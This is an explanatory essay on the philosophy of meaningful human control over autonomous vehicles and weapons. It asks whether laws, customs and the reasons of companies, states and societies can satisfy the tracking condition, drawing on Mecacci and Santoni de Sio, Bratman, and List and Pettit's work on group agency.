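# Can laws and social norms count as the reasons of companies and states in meaningful human control?

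## What does meaningful human control require of a machine?

Meaningful human control is a standard for autonomous systems, which are machines, such as self-driving cars and some weapons, that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. A system meets the standard when people keep enough control over it to remain morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since extended it to cars and other civilian machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned it into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. They call this the tracking condition.

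Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, then argued that a car can satisfy this condition partly by following traffic law and the informal customs of the road, because these reflect what policy-makers or even a whole society intend. One objection is that the condition requires human reasons, and a society is not a human being. Whether this objection holds depends largely on the condition's exact wording.

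*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a passenger who wants her self-driving car to get her home in time for a football match. She would not mind if it went slightly over the speed limit or rolled past a stop sign that drivers often overlook. Traffic law and road etiquette weigh against both, and the car must either stop at the sign or roll past it.

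### Why a person "in the loop" is not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British NGO that works on the law of weapons. The British government had just told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always remain under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note nevertheless described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors as a small technical step, and stated that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

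Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little, because a human sets the parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. It asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

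People often describe human oversight in terms of whether someone is "in the loop", meaning that the machine needs some human step to complete its task. Critics found this test too easy to pass. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates at UN talks in Geneva, made it a premise of the concept that a person who presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, without clarity or awareness, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Kozlovski adds that a human supervisor may have little effect on a system that works far faster, and on a far larger scale, than humans can.

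In its 2013 paper, Article 36 argued that a machine with legal rules built in does not take over the human role, because such rules have force only when people who could break them choose to comply. It was replying to the Ministry, which had treated the rules of proportionality (harm to civilians must not be excessive) and distinction (attackers must tell civilians from combatants) as problems that software might one day solve. The argument may not apply to traffic, since a stop sign calls for far less judgement than proportionality does. Still, counting a machine's obedience to law as a form of human control goes against the general direction of the debate that produced the phrase "meaningful human control".

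### Guidance control

Article 36's list gives a military planner things to check, but it does not explain why they together amount to the kind of control that responsibility requires. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that the word "meaningful" was mainly a placeholder for a definition still to be negotiated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for the missing theory in the philosophy of free will, in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they hold that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if prior causes fully determine them. On their view, responsibility requires guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism (roughly, a decision process) that is the person's own and that responds to reasons.

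Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, which requires that the person really could have done something else. He thinks responsibility needs only guidance control. On this view, we need to examine how the mechanism behind the action works, but we don't need to show that the person could have escaped the causes acting on them.

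A mechanism is responsive enough if, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back, and to act on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but stays indoors because of his phobia. Brainwashing is a failure of ownership, because the decision process may respond well to reasons but somebody else has implanted it. To own the mechanism, a person must believe, on decent evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin also owns that method, and so is still responsible for the result.

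Suppose the football fan drives herself home. She has guidance control at the stop sign if she would brake for a crossing cyclist, however much she wants to see the kick-off, and if the process that leads her to brake or keep going is her own.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven move from a driver to a driverless car by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as some philosophers hold that the mind extends beyond the brain into tools. If they are right, handing a decision to a machine does not by itself end human responsibility for it. But somebody has to decide whose reasons the car should respond to, because it involves a passenger, designers, a manufacturer and a traffic authority. Fischer and Ravizza hardly needed to ask whose reasons mattered, since they dealt mainly with one person at a time.

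Their theory has two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must be demonstrably "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" (italics in original), however many layers of software or hardware separate a person from the final effect.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, meaning that the person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to follow both the morally relevant facts, such as whether there is a cyclist at the junction, and the reasons of the relevant people in this way. The car should stop at the stop sign if those reasons favour stopping, and it should be a car that would drive on if they favoured driving on.

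Good behaviour on a given occasion therefore proves little. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A car that stops at a junction only because a parked van usually narrows the road there has the same defect, and it will appear to obey the law until the van moves. They require a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand, not perfection.

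The tracing condition requires that what the system does trace back to a sound moral understanding of the matter in one or more "relevant human persons", people who design the system or interact with it. At least one of them must be in a position both to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found in simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. This is unsurprising, since tracing depends on what somebody understands.

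Tracing requires one or more "human persons", so a company or a ministry cannot fill the role. Tracking requires "human moral reasons", but the formula does not settle who must have them, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. Their one explicit constraint is that "these should be *human* agents", and their list of candidates runs from designers and programmers to legislators and policy-makers. The list therefore includes lawmakers, but as individual people. Later, when discussing cars, they describe traffic rules as something that society defines through the public authority. Their abstract is narrower than either passage and mentions only the humans who design and deploy the system. They probably did not intend three different theories, but readers on both sides of the dispute about norms can find support in the text.

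It is also unclear how far tracking requires a system to behave lawfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, to gain an advantage through an unlawful attack. In their view, the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and the commander is culpable. Yet in a footnote they require a system to track "the moral and legal reasons relevant in a given context", and they expect a self-driving car always to comply with all the traffic rules. These passages are consistent only if the relevant agents and reasons change from case to case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree, on moral grounds, about whether a particular system meets it.

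### Norms, reasons and responsibility gaps

A legal norm is a rule that a legal authority makes or recognises. For example, drivers have a legal duty to stop at a stop sign, even on a street where most drivers ignore it.

A social norm is an informal rule sustained by shared expectations, often with no author. Suppose drivers at the football fan's junction customarily let one car in from the side road before moving on. No statute contains this rule and nobody could name its inventor, yet a driver who refuses will get angry looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a car to comply with the official rules and also with some "unwritten conventions" that reflect the interests of road users, though possibly not with one driver's private version of them.

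"Reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts, and philosophers often take it to consist of a belief and a desire. The passenger would tell the car to roll on because she wants to see the kick-off and believes that skipping the stop will save time. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A cyclist hidden behind a van is a normative reason for stopping, even if the passenger doesn't know the cyclist is there.

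Writers on meaningful human control do not always distinguish between kinds of reasons. Kozlovski observes that "moral reason" is often a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values alike. Suryana restates the tracking condition in terms of "normative reasons", a phrase the 2018 definition does not contain. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the reasons a system must track are normative ones.

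A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose the car rolls past the stop sign and hits the cyclist. The manufacturer knew that the software sometimes misses signs, but used its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the user. The passenger accepted the terms and badly overestimated the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this pattern in vehicles that share the driving with a human. Tracing fails because no single person both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it.

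Kozlovski cites a crash that raised such questions. In 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Observers could hold the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on public roads, or Uber itself responsible. Philosophers dispute whether true responsibility gaps exist. The theory is compatible with either view, since its practical aim is for designers to establish clear lines of responsibility that somebody can act on when necessary.

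### The wide sense of "system"

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "driving system" to mean the vehicle together with the people who use it, the traffic environment, and the social, legal and political infrastructure. They want every part of this system, including the humans, to be as responsive to reasons as possible. Poor training or a badly designed junction can therefore weaken control, and fixing the problem may not require changing the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if planners gave automated vehicles separate lanes.

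The wide sense also explains how control could rise while people drive less. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from traffic psychologist John Michon's older model, which divides driving into strategical planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, such as steering and braking. On their reading of Michon, a person controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to the person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The passenger on her way home still chooses the destination but has handed over most of the rest. By that measure, she has less control than a driver would, and the software counts as a controller.

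Tracking brings in more people, because an automated car can respond to its user's wish to be home, the designer's caution, and the policy-maker's decision to regulate a junction. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a "proximity scale" according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour.

A human driver who respects the law also responds to the policy-maker's reasons, so automation adds control only where the car responds to those reasons more reliably than she would. It adds *human* control only if the reasons belong to the right kind of agent. Designers and policy-makers qualify because they are people. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also include "the society as a whole" among the agents whose intentions and plans a vehicle might respond to. They also treat traffic norms both as part of the system that people are trying to control and as a source of reasons for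 controlling it.

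## How did laws and social norms come to count as reasons?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted an automated car to respond to signs, traffic lights, and formal and informal traffic norms as well as to its driver's plans. They admitted that this "might seem odd at first", because the tracking condition refers to human reasons and a traffic light is not one. They answered that infrastructure and norms "can be said to reflect" the intentions of designers, policy-makers or even the surrounding society.

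That answer is one sentence long, with a promise of more detail later in the article. That detail is scattered, and most of it is about drivers rather than governments.

### Michon's driver and Bratman's plans

In Michon's hierarchy of three levels of driving, each level coordinates and constrains the one below. A plan to go home by the ring road determines where a driver must change lanes and turn, and each turn requires particular movements of the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew their own definition of control from Michon's model, which described only a driver's tasks. They admitted that it is unclear how closely the three levels correspond to control in general.

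They thought this definition was too easy to satisfy. A person might count as controlling a car merely because it was heading for her chosen destination, even if she had no idea how it made its decisions. The definition also counts software as a controller, but they write that only humans can be held responsible for a technical system's mistakes. They were contrasting people with machines, but taken literally, the remark also excludes companies and states. This is awkward because four pages later they allow such bodies to have meaningful human control.

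Michon's hierarchy goes no higher than the driver's own plans, so it has no place for a policy-maker. To go further, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies what intentions are and how reasons explain what people do. They began with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes doing something intentionally (opening a door), acting with a further intention (entering a flat in order to steal) and intending something one has not yet begun to do (going to the cinema tonight). They took from Anscombe the idea that intentions lie at different distances from action, and the view that intentions matter mainly because they make behaviour intelligible, and much less because they cause it.

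Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, later developed an account of plans. The article quotes him through another philosopher, Alfred Mele, who supplied the labels "proximal" and "distal". A proximal intention is about what someone is doing now, while a distal intention is about the less immediate future and is usually part of a larger plan. On Bratman's account, distal intentions help people coordinate their own activities over time and with each other, because these intentions can control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and dispose people to keep their other intentions consistent with them. The football fan who intends to be home for the kick-off will not also agree to meet a friend in town at that hour, and she need not reconsider going home at every junction.

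Bratman's distal intentions match Michon's strategical level, and his proximal intentions match Michon's operational level. Michon has three classes and Bratman has two, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard both schemes as divisions of one continuous range.

### Distal reasons before norms

They had already used the distinction a year earlier, in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018). In a truck platoon, several trucks closely follow a leader whose driver sets the route for all of them. In the paper's example, a platoon is on its way from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to skip it, without telling anyone. Some of the drivers behind him notice, take over the steering and use the exit. The others stay in the platoon and are stranded in a provincial town, and the company's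 chief executive fires every driver who arrives late.

Calvert and colleagues judge that only the lead driver had meaningful control, whereas the executive thinks every driver was in control because each could have turned the wheel. The following trucks would respond to a hand on the wheel, but the designers had not made them respond to their drivers' plan to reach Rotterdam on time. Even the drivers who took the exit were partly lucky, because their trucks would have carried them past it if they had looked away. One remedy would let the leader steer a truck only while his reasons are compatible with those of the driver inside it. Each truck would leave the platoon automatically when the two drivers' plans diverged, so more automation would give its driver more control.

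Every reason in this example belongs to a driver. The company wants its cargo delivered, and an angry executive represents it, but Calvert and colleagues count the delivery only as part of the drivers' plans. They list no law or custom among the reasons a truck should track.

The main case in the 2019 article has a similar structure. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode crashed into a lorry, and the driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded to proximal intentions, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked in time, but not to his plan to arrive safely. This was because its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and because it could not adopt another strategy, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane, when he failed to react to its warnings. They call this a control gap. They mention in passing that other road users also intended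 to avoid an accident, but the case depends on a conflict between two of the driver's own reasons.

These examples make a good case for distal reasons. A machine can respond to someone's every movement and still disrupt their plans, and that person seems to lack control in an important sense. But the examples concern only one person's plans, so they don't show whether the reasons of people outside the vehicle should count, let alone those of a state.

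### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio credit the legal philosopher Joseph Raz with suggesting that rules can be reasons for action because, like plans, they coordinate and structure more proximal intentions. They extend the range of reasons beyond the driver's plans to include norms and values, which produces their proximity scale.

Intentions to brake or steer right are at the near end of the scale, plans such as driving home are further out, and norms and values are further still. The order depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons, the ones further out, usually come earlier and are made up of simpler ones. A plan to drive home breaks down into a choice of roads, a road into turns, and a turn into braking, steering and accelerating, which usually don't break down further. The more complex reasons affect behaviour only through the simpler ones.

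Only the relative position of reasons matters. If someone on Earth intends to steer a rover on Mars away from a crater, the rover responds about fourteen minutes later, but the delay does not change the order of the reasons. A user also does not need a reason at every level. For example, a train passenger plans to arrive somewhere at a certain time without intending any particular speed or route.

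Several reasons can explain the same behaviour. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, and because she wants an early night to do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the "accordion effect", a term they take from Donald Davidson, because an explanation can expand or contract to include more or fewer of these reasons.

They then match types of reasons to types of agents. Drivers and other users typically have the more proximal reasons. A government has more distal ones, which it "expresses" through laws and regulations, and these constrain individual plans much as a plan constrains the turns along a route. Once designers know who has each reason, they can work out who controls the system, or could. They thought designers needed this framework because, without it, an instruction to track the "relevant" reasons would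 invite arbitrary choices. They also used the scale to build a simple two-rule procedure for cases where reasons conflict.

Time and complexity may not always put reasons in the same order. The rule at the football fan's junction is much older than her wish to see the kick-off, so by time it is the more distal reason. But "stop here" is a very simple instruction, whereas getting home for the match involves a series of roads and turns, so by complexity her wish is the more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would probably reply that the norm in question is the general duty to obey signs, which covers every trip. That seems reasonable, but a norm can be general without having many parts.

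A larger change is that the reasons on the scale need not all belong to one person. When a plan or a rule explains why a driver stopped, the driver herself had the plan or took the rule into account, so all the reasons in the accordion are hers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that they are using this structure in a new way, to relate human reasons to the behaviour of systems with human and non-human parts, but they do not discuss how this changes the role of norms. They first treat a law as a reason *for* the driver to stop, but on the scale they treat it as a reason *of* the government. The football fan could have a reason to obey the law even if governments had no reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could perhaps have defended norms as human reasons on that basis, but they relied instead on the intentions that norms reflect.

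### Whose intentions?

Their list of those whose intentions a norm may reflect includes designers and policy-makers, who are people, and society, which is not a person. Three pages later they write that a system can be under the meaningful human control of more than one agent, "or even" of supraindividual agents (agents above the level of individual people), such as a company, a society or a state. On the next page they add that a government expresses its reasons through laws.

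They use "or even" both when they add society to the list and when they introduce supraindividual agents, so they seem to have known that they were stretching the idea. They do not argue for the extension. In a footnote to the discussion of Raz, they acknowledge that shared norms raise the question of collective intentionality, or how several people can intend something together, but leave it aside for reasons of space.

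Steven Umbrello, a philosopher who applied the theory to automated homes, turned these remarks into a firmer claim. In *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (2020), he credits the two authors with arguing that legal and social norms reflect the intentions and reasons of supraindividual agents, such as organisations, companies and states. He cites the fourth page of their article, which has the sentence about designers, policy-makers and society. But supraindividual agents appear only on the seventh page, in a sentence that is about who can have control and does not mention norms.

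Umbrello therefore combines two claims into one, leaving out the designers, the policy-makers and society. Umbrello also states outright that norms reflect these intentions, replacing the more cautious "can be said to reflect".

This is a fair reading for states, because the remark about governments and laws supports it directly. The support is much weaker for companies. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never describe a law or a custom as reflecting what a company intends, and a car manufacturer normally has to obey traffic law rather than write it. In one of Umbrello's own examples, the company's distal reason is that its device should comply with existing norms or laws, which somebody else made.

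He also expects that giving organisations and states a share of control will make it clearer who is responsible. Sharing control cannot be enough on its own, because the tracing condition still requires an individual who understands the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted individuals along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes before they happen, and counting a state's reasons does not ensure that such people exist.

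The texts support two accounts of why a norm matters for tracking. On the individual reading, it matters because it expresses the intentions of particular people, such as the policy-makers who drafted it. On the institutional reading, it matters because it is a reason of a company, society or state as such. The references to designers and policy-makers fit the individual reading. The article's closing claim, that vehicles should respond to the reasons of "other agents in society" as reflected in moral and legal norms, also fits it on the whole. The remarks about supraindividual agents, the government and "the society as a whole" fit the institutional reading better. Umbrello's restatement fits only the institutional reading.

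The choice between the individual and institutional readings matters in practice. Suppose the official who ordered the stop sign has retired, and her successor thinks it is pointless but hasn't got round to removing it. On the individual reading, it is hard to say whose intention the car responds to when it stops, since the only person who wanted the sign no longer works there. On the institutional reading, the traffic authority may still intend cars to stop until it withdraws the sign, whatever its staff privately think. The institutional reading handles this case better, but its defenders have to show that a traffic authority can have intentions and that these count as human. The individual reading avoids this problem because the official is a person.

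Custom is harder to explain on either reading, because nobody enacted a practice such as letting one car in from the side road. On the individual reading, the relevant people would have to be the drivers who keep the custom going. On the institutional reading, the relevant agent would have to be a society, which is much less organised than a traffic authority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention formal and informal norms together but do not explain how the account applies to each.

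### The argument in six premises

The argument can be set out in six premises. The numbering and order are not Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own.

1. A system under meaningful human control must respond to some legal and social norms, as well as to its user's reasons.
2. Under the tracking condition, only responses to human reasons count.
3. Legal and social norms express the intentions of institutions, such as states and societies, or of their members.
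4. Institutions can have reasons of their own.
5. Intentions of the kind that norms express are reasons of the kind that a system must track.
6. Such reasons are human in the sense that the tracking condition requires.

If these premises are true, a system that follows norms is responding to human reasons and can satisfy the tracking condition partly by doing so. Premises 1 and 2 create the problem, and the other four are meant to solve it. The institutional reading needs all six premises. The individual reading doesn't need premise 4, and its premise 6 needs almost no further argument because policy-makers are people.

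Most of the argument for Premise 1 is meant to show that a system must respond to more than its user's immediate intentions. The Tesla case supports including the driver's own plans. The argument for including norms relies mostly on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who had already required automated cars to obey traffic rules. The paper accepts that reasonable people may disagree about which norms a system should track.

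A critic could agree that cars must obey the law but deny that this has anything to do with tracking. Obedience might matter for safety, or simply because the law applies to cars. Law also had a different role in the earlier theory. In discussing military targeting procedures, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that whether someone is in control of an outcome depends partly on their position in a recognised structure of duties. They concluded that meaningful human control over autonomous weapons requires a suitable system of social and legal rules. A law could play that role without being anyone's reason. For instance, a statute might make a named engineer at the manufacturer answerable for missed stop signs, which could help close a responsibility gap even though the car never responds to the statute.

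Premise 2, the restriction to human reasons, comes from the 2018 definition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept it, because otherwise norms would not have seemed odd to them. They come closest to defending it when they remark that only humans can be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. They do loosen the wording, however. The original condition concerned "human moral reasons", but they usually write of relevant human reasons to act, and in one place they put "moral" in brackets.

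They assert Premise 3, that norms carry somebody's intentions, and the fuller explanation they promised is little more than the remark about governments and the place of norms on the scale. They also say that norms "reflect" intentions but that a government "expresses" its reasons through laws, which is a stronger claim. A worn path across a lawn reflects where people wanted to walk, although nobody made it to express anything. A statute plainly does more than reflect intentions, but it is not obvious that the custom at the side road does.

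The article assumes that institutions can have reasons (Premise 4), and more or less acknowledges this in its footnote on collective intentionality. Not defending the assumption is understandable in an article on vehicle design, but it leaves the institutional reading without one of its main supports.

**Premise 5.** The discussion of Anscombe, Bratman and Raz gives some support for treating intentions as reasons, because it places intentions, plans and norms on a single scale. But these are motivating reasons, meaning reasons that explain what someone does. The discussion doesn't settle whether they are also the moral reasons that the 2018 condition mentions.

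Some writers avoid the difficulty by defining "reasons" broadly. Calvert and colleagues use the word for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, and Umbrello's definition is about as broad. Such definitions count an intention as a reason, but they also count a phobia, since a phobia can motivate and explain someone's staying indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used the agoraphobic as an example of someone who *fails* to respond to reasons, so their theory needs a narrower definition.

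**Premise 6.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe companies, societies and states as able to have meaningful *human* control, but they never argue that an institution's reasons are human. By "human" they may have meant only "not a machine", which would exclude the car's computer but include a traffic authority. That reading would fit their complaint that Michon's model does not distinguish people from software. But they objected to counting software as a controller because only humans can be held responsible, so they would then have to explain how a traffic authority can be held responsible.

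## Can a company, a state or a society have reasons of its own?

People often say that an institution wants or believes something, for example that a carmaker wants to sell more vans or that a government thinks a junction is dangerous. Such statements are often true, but they may only summarise what managers and officials want and think. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that institutions can have reasons of their own. If talk of a government's reasons only summarises its officials' reasons, the institutional reading becomes a version of the individual reading.

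Mecacci and Santoni de Sio group companies, societies and states together, but these are organised very differently, so some could have reasons of their own while others do not.

### French on corporate intention

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies have intentions, and he developed the argument in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He started from Donald Davidson's account of agency, in which a person is the agent of an event if it can be truly described as something the person did intentionally. Because a company has no body and can act only through its members, French had to explain when an employee's action is also the company's action, done for the company's reasons.

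His answer was the company's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, which sets out the company's posts and their powers, and rules for recognising when a decision by the people in those posts is the company's decision. Suppose a carmaker's head of safety signs a form that delays a launch until the software reads stop signs more reliably. She may sign it only because she wants to go home early. But if her post carries authority over launches and company policy is to hold back unsafe cars, then the company has delayed the launch to prevent crashes, even though that was not her reason for signing.

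Critics objected that if the official structure defines what a company does, no company could act illegally, because a company's charter does not authorise crime. If the structure instead includes the way managers actually make decisions, it no longer gives a standard for distinguishing the company's acts from its managers' misconduct. French can probably avoid this problem by distinguishing rules about who decides from rules about what they may decide. If a board follows the correct procedure and votes to hide a defect, the decision is illegal but still the company's.

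Another objection is harder to answer. Critics said French had changed the meaning of "intend", and that in his sense plants, animals and chess computers could have intentions too. This would be a problem for the tracking condition, because the car's own software might then have intentions.

### List and Pettit's conditions

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defined agents in general terms and argued that some groups fit the definition. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their three conditions for agency, which are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. The definition is functional, which means that it depends on what these states do, regardless of what they are made of.

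Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a simple robot whose only goal is to set fallen bottles and cups upright. He counts the robot as an agent because it registers each object's size, shape and position and adjusts its movements accordingly. Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it reliably turns towards the sun, because it adjusts only to the sun's angle. He therefore accepts, at least for machines, what French's critics regarded as absurd. A self-driving car would easily pass his test, so anyone who uses the test to count companies as agents will need another reason to exclude the car's software.

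If a company believes a junction is dangerous, wants fewer crashes and changes its software as a result, the belief and the desire together explain the change, which makes them a motivating reason in the usual sense. It is harder to show that they belong to the company.

Pettit thinks a group must do more than act together to be an agent. He describes people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They act together and on purpose, but they are not a group agent. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if its members had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making new plans, so there is usually a fact about how it would respond if circumstances changed, even after its staff had changed. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility.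 He notes that what the beach group lacks corresponds broadly to French's internal decision structure.

The members of a group agent must also play their parts intentionally, although Pettit's standard for this is low. A worker who fits brakes only for the wage still plays her part intentionally if she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does, even if she took the job to avoid starving.

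Finally, the group needs a voice that settles what it thinks and wants. Pettit takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a group following a single spokesperson. When the spokesperson announces that the group intends something, the announcement makes it true, because the members have agreed to act accordingly. Pettit adds that this model may be misleading, since a group under one person's complete direction might be better described as a powerful individual with many helpers. Hobbes thought that a majority vote could replace the spokesperson, but Pettit's main argument is that it often cannot.

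### A board of three

Suppose the three directors on a carmaker's board, A, B and C, must decide whether to add a safeguard that slows the car whenever its cameras cannot read a sign. All three agree that the company should add it if and only if the risk is serious and the safeguard is affordable. They vote as follows.

| | Is the risk serious? | Is the safeguard affordable? | Should we add it? |
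|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority holds that the risk is serious and the safeguard affordable, yet votes against adding the safeguard. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma, because a group may have to choose between following its members' votes and being rational as a group.

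The problem was first noticed in courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) repeats an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a defendant should get a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the confession. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another only the one about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

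The carmaker's board can be consistent only by overruling a majority of its members on at least one question. If it adds the safeguard, it overrules B and C. If it decides the safeguard is unaffordable, it overrules A and C, and if it decides the risk is not serious, it overrules A and B.

A different voting threshold would not help. Suppose the company settles each question separately by counting votes, gives every director equal weight, uses the same threshold for every claim and its denial, and always reaches an answer. If two votes out of three are enough, the company reaches the inconsistent result in the table. Otherwise, it must side with the lone dissenter each time and conclude that the risk is not serious, that the safeguard is unaffordable, and that it should add the safeguard anyway. List and Pettit proved a general theorem of this kind in 2002, and Pettit reports that later results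 extend the problem to roughly any procedure that derives the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue.

They infer that a group's attitude to a question is not a simple function of its members' attitudes to the same question. Suppose the directors vote only on risk and cost, and the company draws the conclusion that follows. With the votes in the table, the company adds the safeguard. If B and C had both thought the risk trivial and the safeguard too expensive, the company would not add it, but the directors' opinions on whether to add it would be the same, with one in favour and two against. Someone who knew only those opinions could not work out what the company would decide.

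The company's view still depends on its directors, because anyone who knew all their answers and the procedure could derive it. List's *Group agency and social ontology* accordingly says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Pettit used stronger language in a 2001 draft of *Groups with Minds of their Own*, describing the mind of such a group as "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members".

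The board of three doesn't justify that language. If the company adds the safeguard, its answers to all three questions match A's, so its combination of views is one that a director already holds. A case with three criteria supports Pettit better. In the vote described in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), a blog post, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each employee doubts a different criterion, two of the three accept each one, but all three reject the proposal. A group that reasons from its votes on the criteria will then adopt a measure that all its members oppose.

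Pettit proposes a straw vote. The members vote on each question in turn and check every new result against the earlier ones. If they find a conflict, they discuss it and give up at least one of the conflicting results. The carmaker's directors would have to stop after their third vote and choose which majority to overrule. Pettit thinks that if nobody gave way, the group would fail as an agent and might have to dissolve. A group could also appoint a committee to draw up the consistent combinations of answers and let the members choose among them. Either way, the members together form a view that their separate votes did not determine.

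### Does the company have reasons, or only decisions?

The choice of procedure also affects whether the company has a reason for what it does. Suppose the directors vote only on whether to add the safeguard, and reject it by two votes to one. B voted against it because of the cost, and C because he thought the risk was small. The company has made a decision, but it has no view about the cost or the risk, so it is hard to say what its reason was. If the directors instead vote on the risk and the cost, and the decision follows from those votes, the company has a reason that it can state and later revise. French's structure alone shows that a company can make decisions, but to have reasons of its own, the company also needs a way to settle the considerations behind them.

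A board that votes on the premises may still form beliefs badly. B thinks the risk is serious but doesn't want the safeguard. If he expects the company to derive its decision from its votes on the premises, he can pretend to think the risk is small. The company will then officially hold that the risk is not serious, although two of its three directors privately believe it is. Critics of List and Pettit argue that such tactics give groups false beliefs of a kind we would not expect from an agent. This is a weakness, but people also deceive themselves when the truth is inconvenient, and they remain agents. It would be worse if a company's official beliefs merely followed from what its directors wanted, because its stated reasons would then no longer explain its behaviour.

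*Accounting for groups* raises an empirical objection, using data on how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements. The board's judgements can violate each of List and Pettit's assumptions about how groups form judgements, and the paper explains the violations straightforwardly in terms of the individuals involved. A group agent that first seems irreducible can turn out to be reducible when we look closely at how its members deliberate. This case counts against inferring that a group has a mind of its own from a theorem, without looking at how the group works, though one board cannot show that no group has one.

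### Shared intentions without a group agent

Many philosophers think we can explain what groups do without treating the group as an agent in addition to its members. Michael Bratman, whose account of individual plans helped produce the proximity scale, also has a theory of shared intention. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends this to happen through the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their shared intention consists of these related attitudes in two minds. Pettit cites Bratman's theory when discussing his beach rescuers. He accepts that they share an intention in this sense and denies only that this makes them a group agent.

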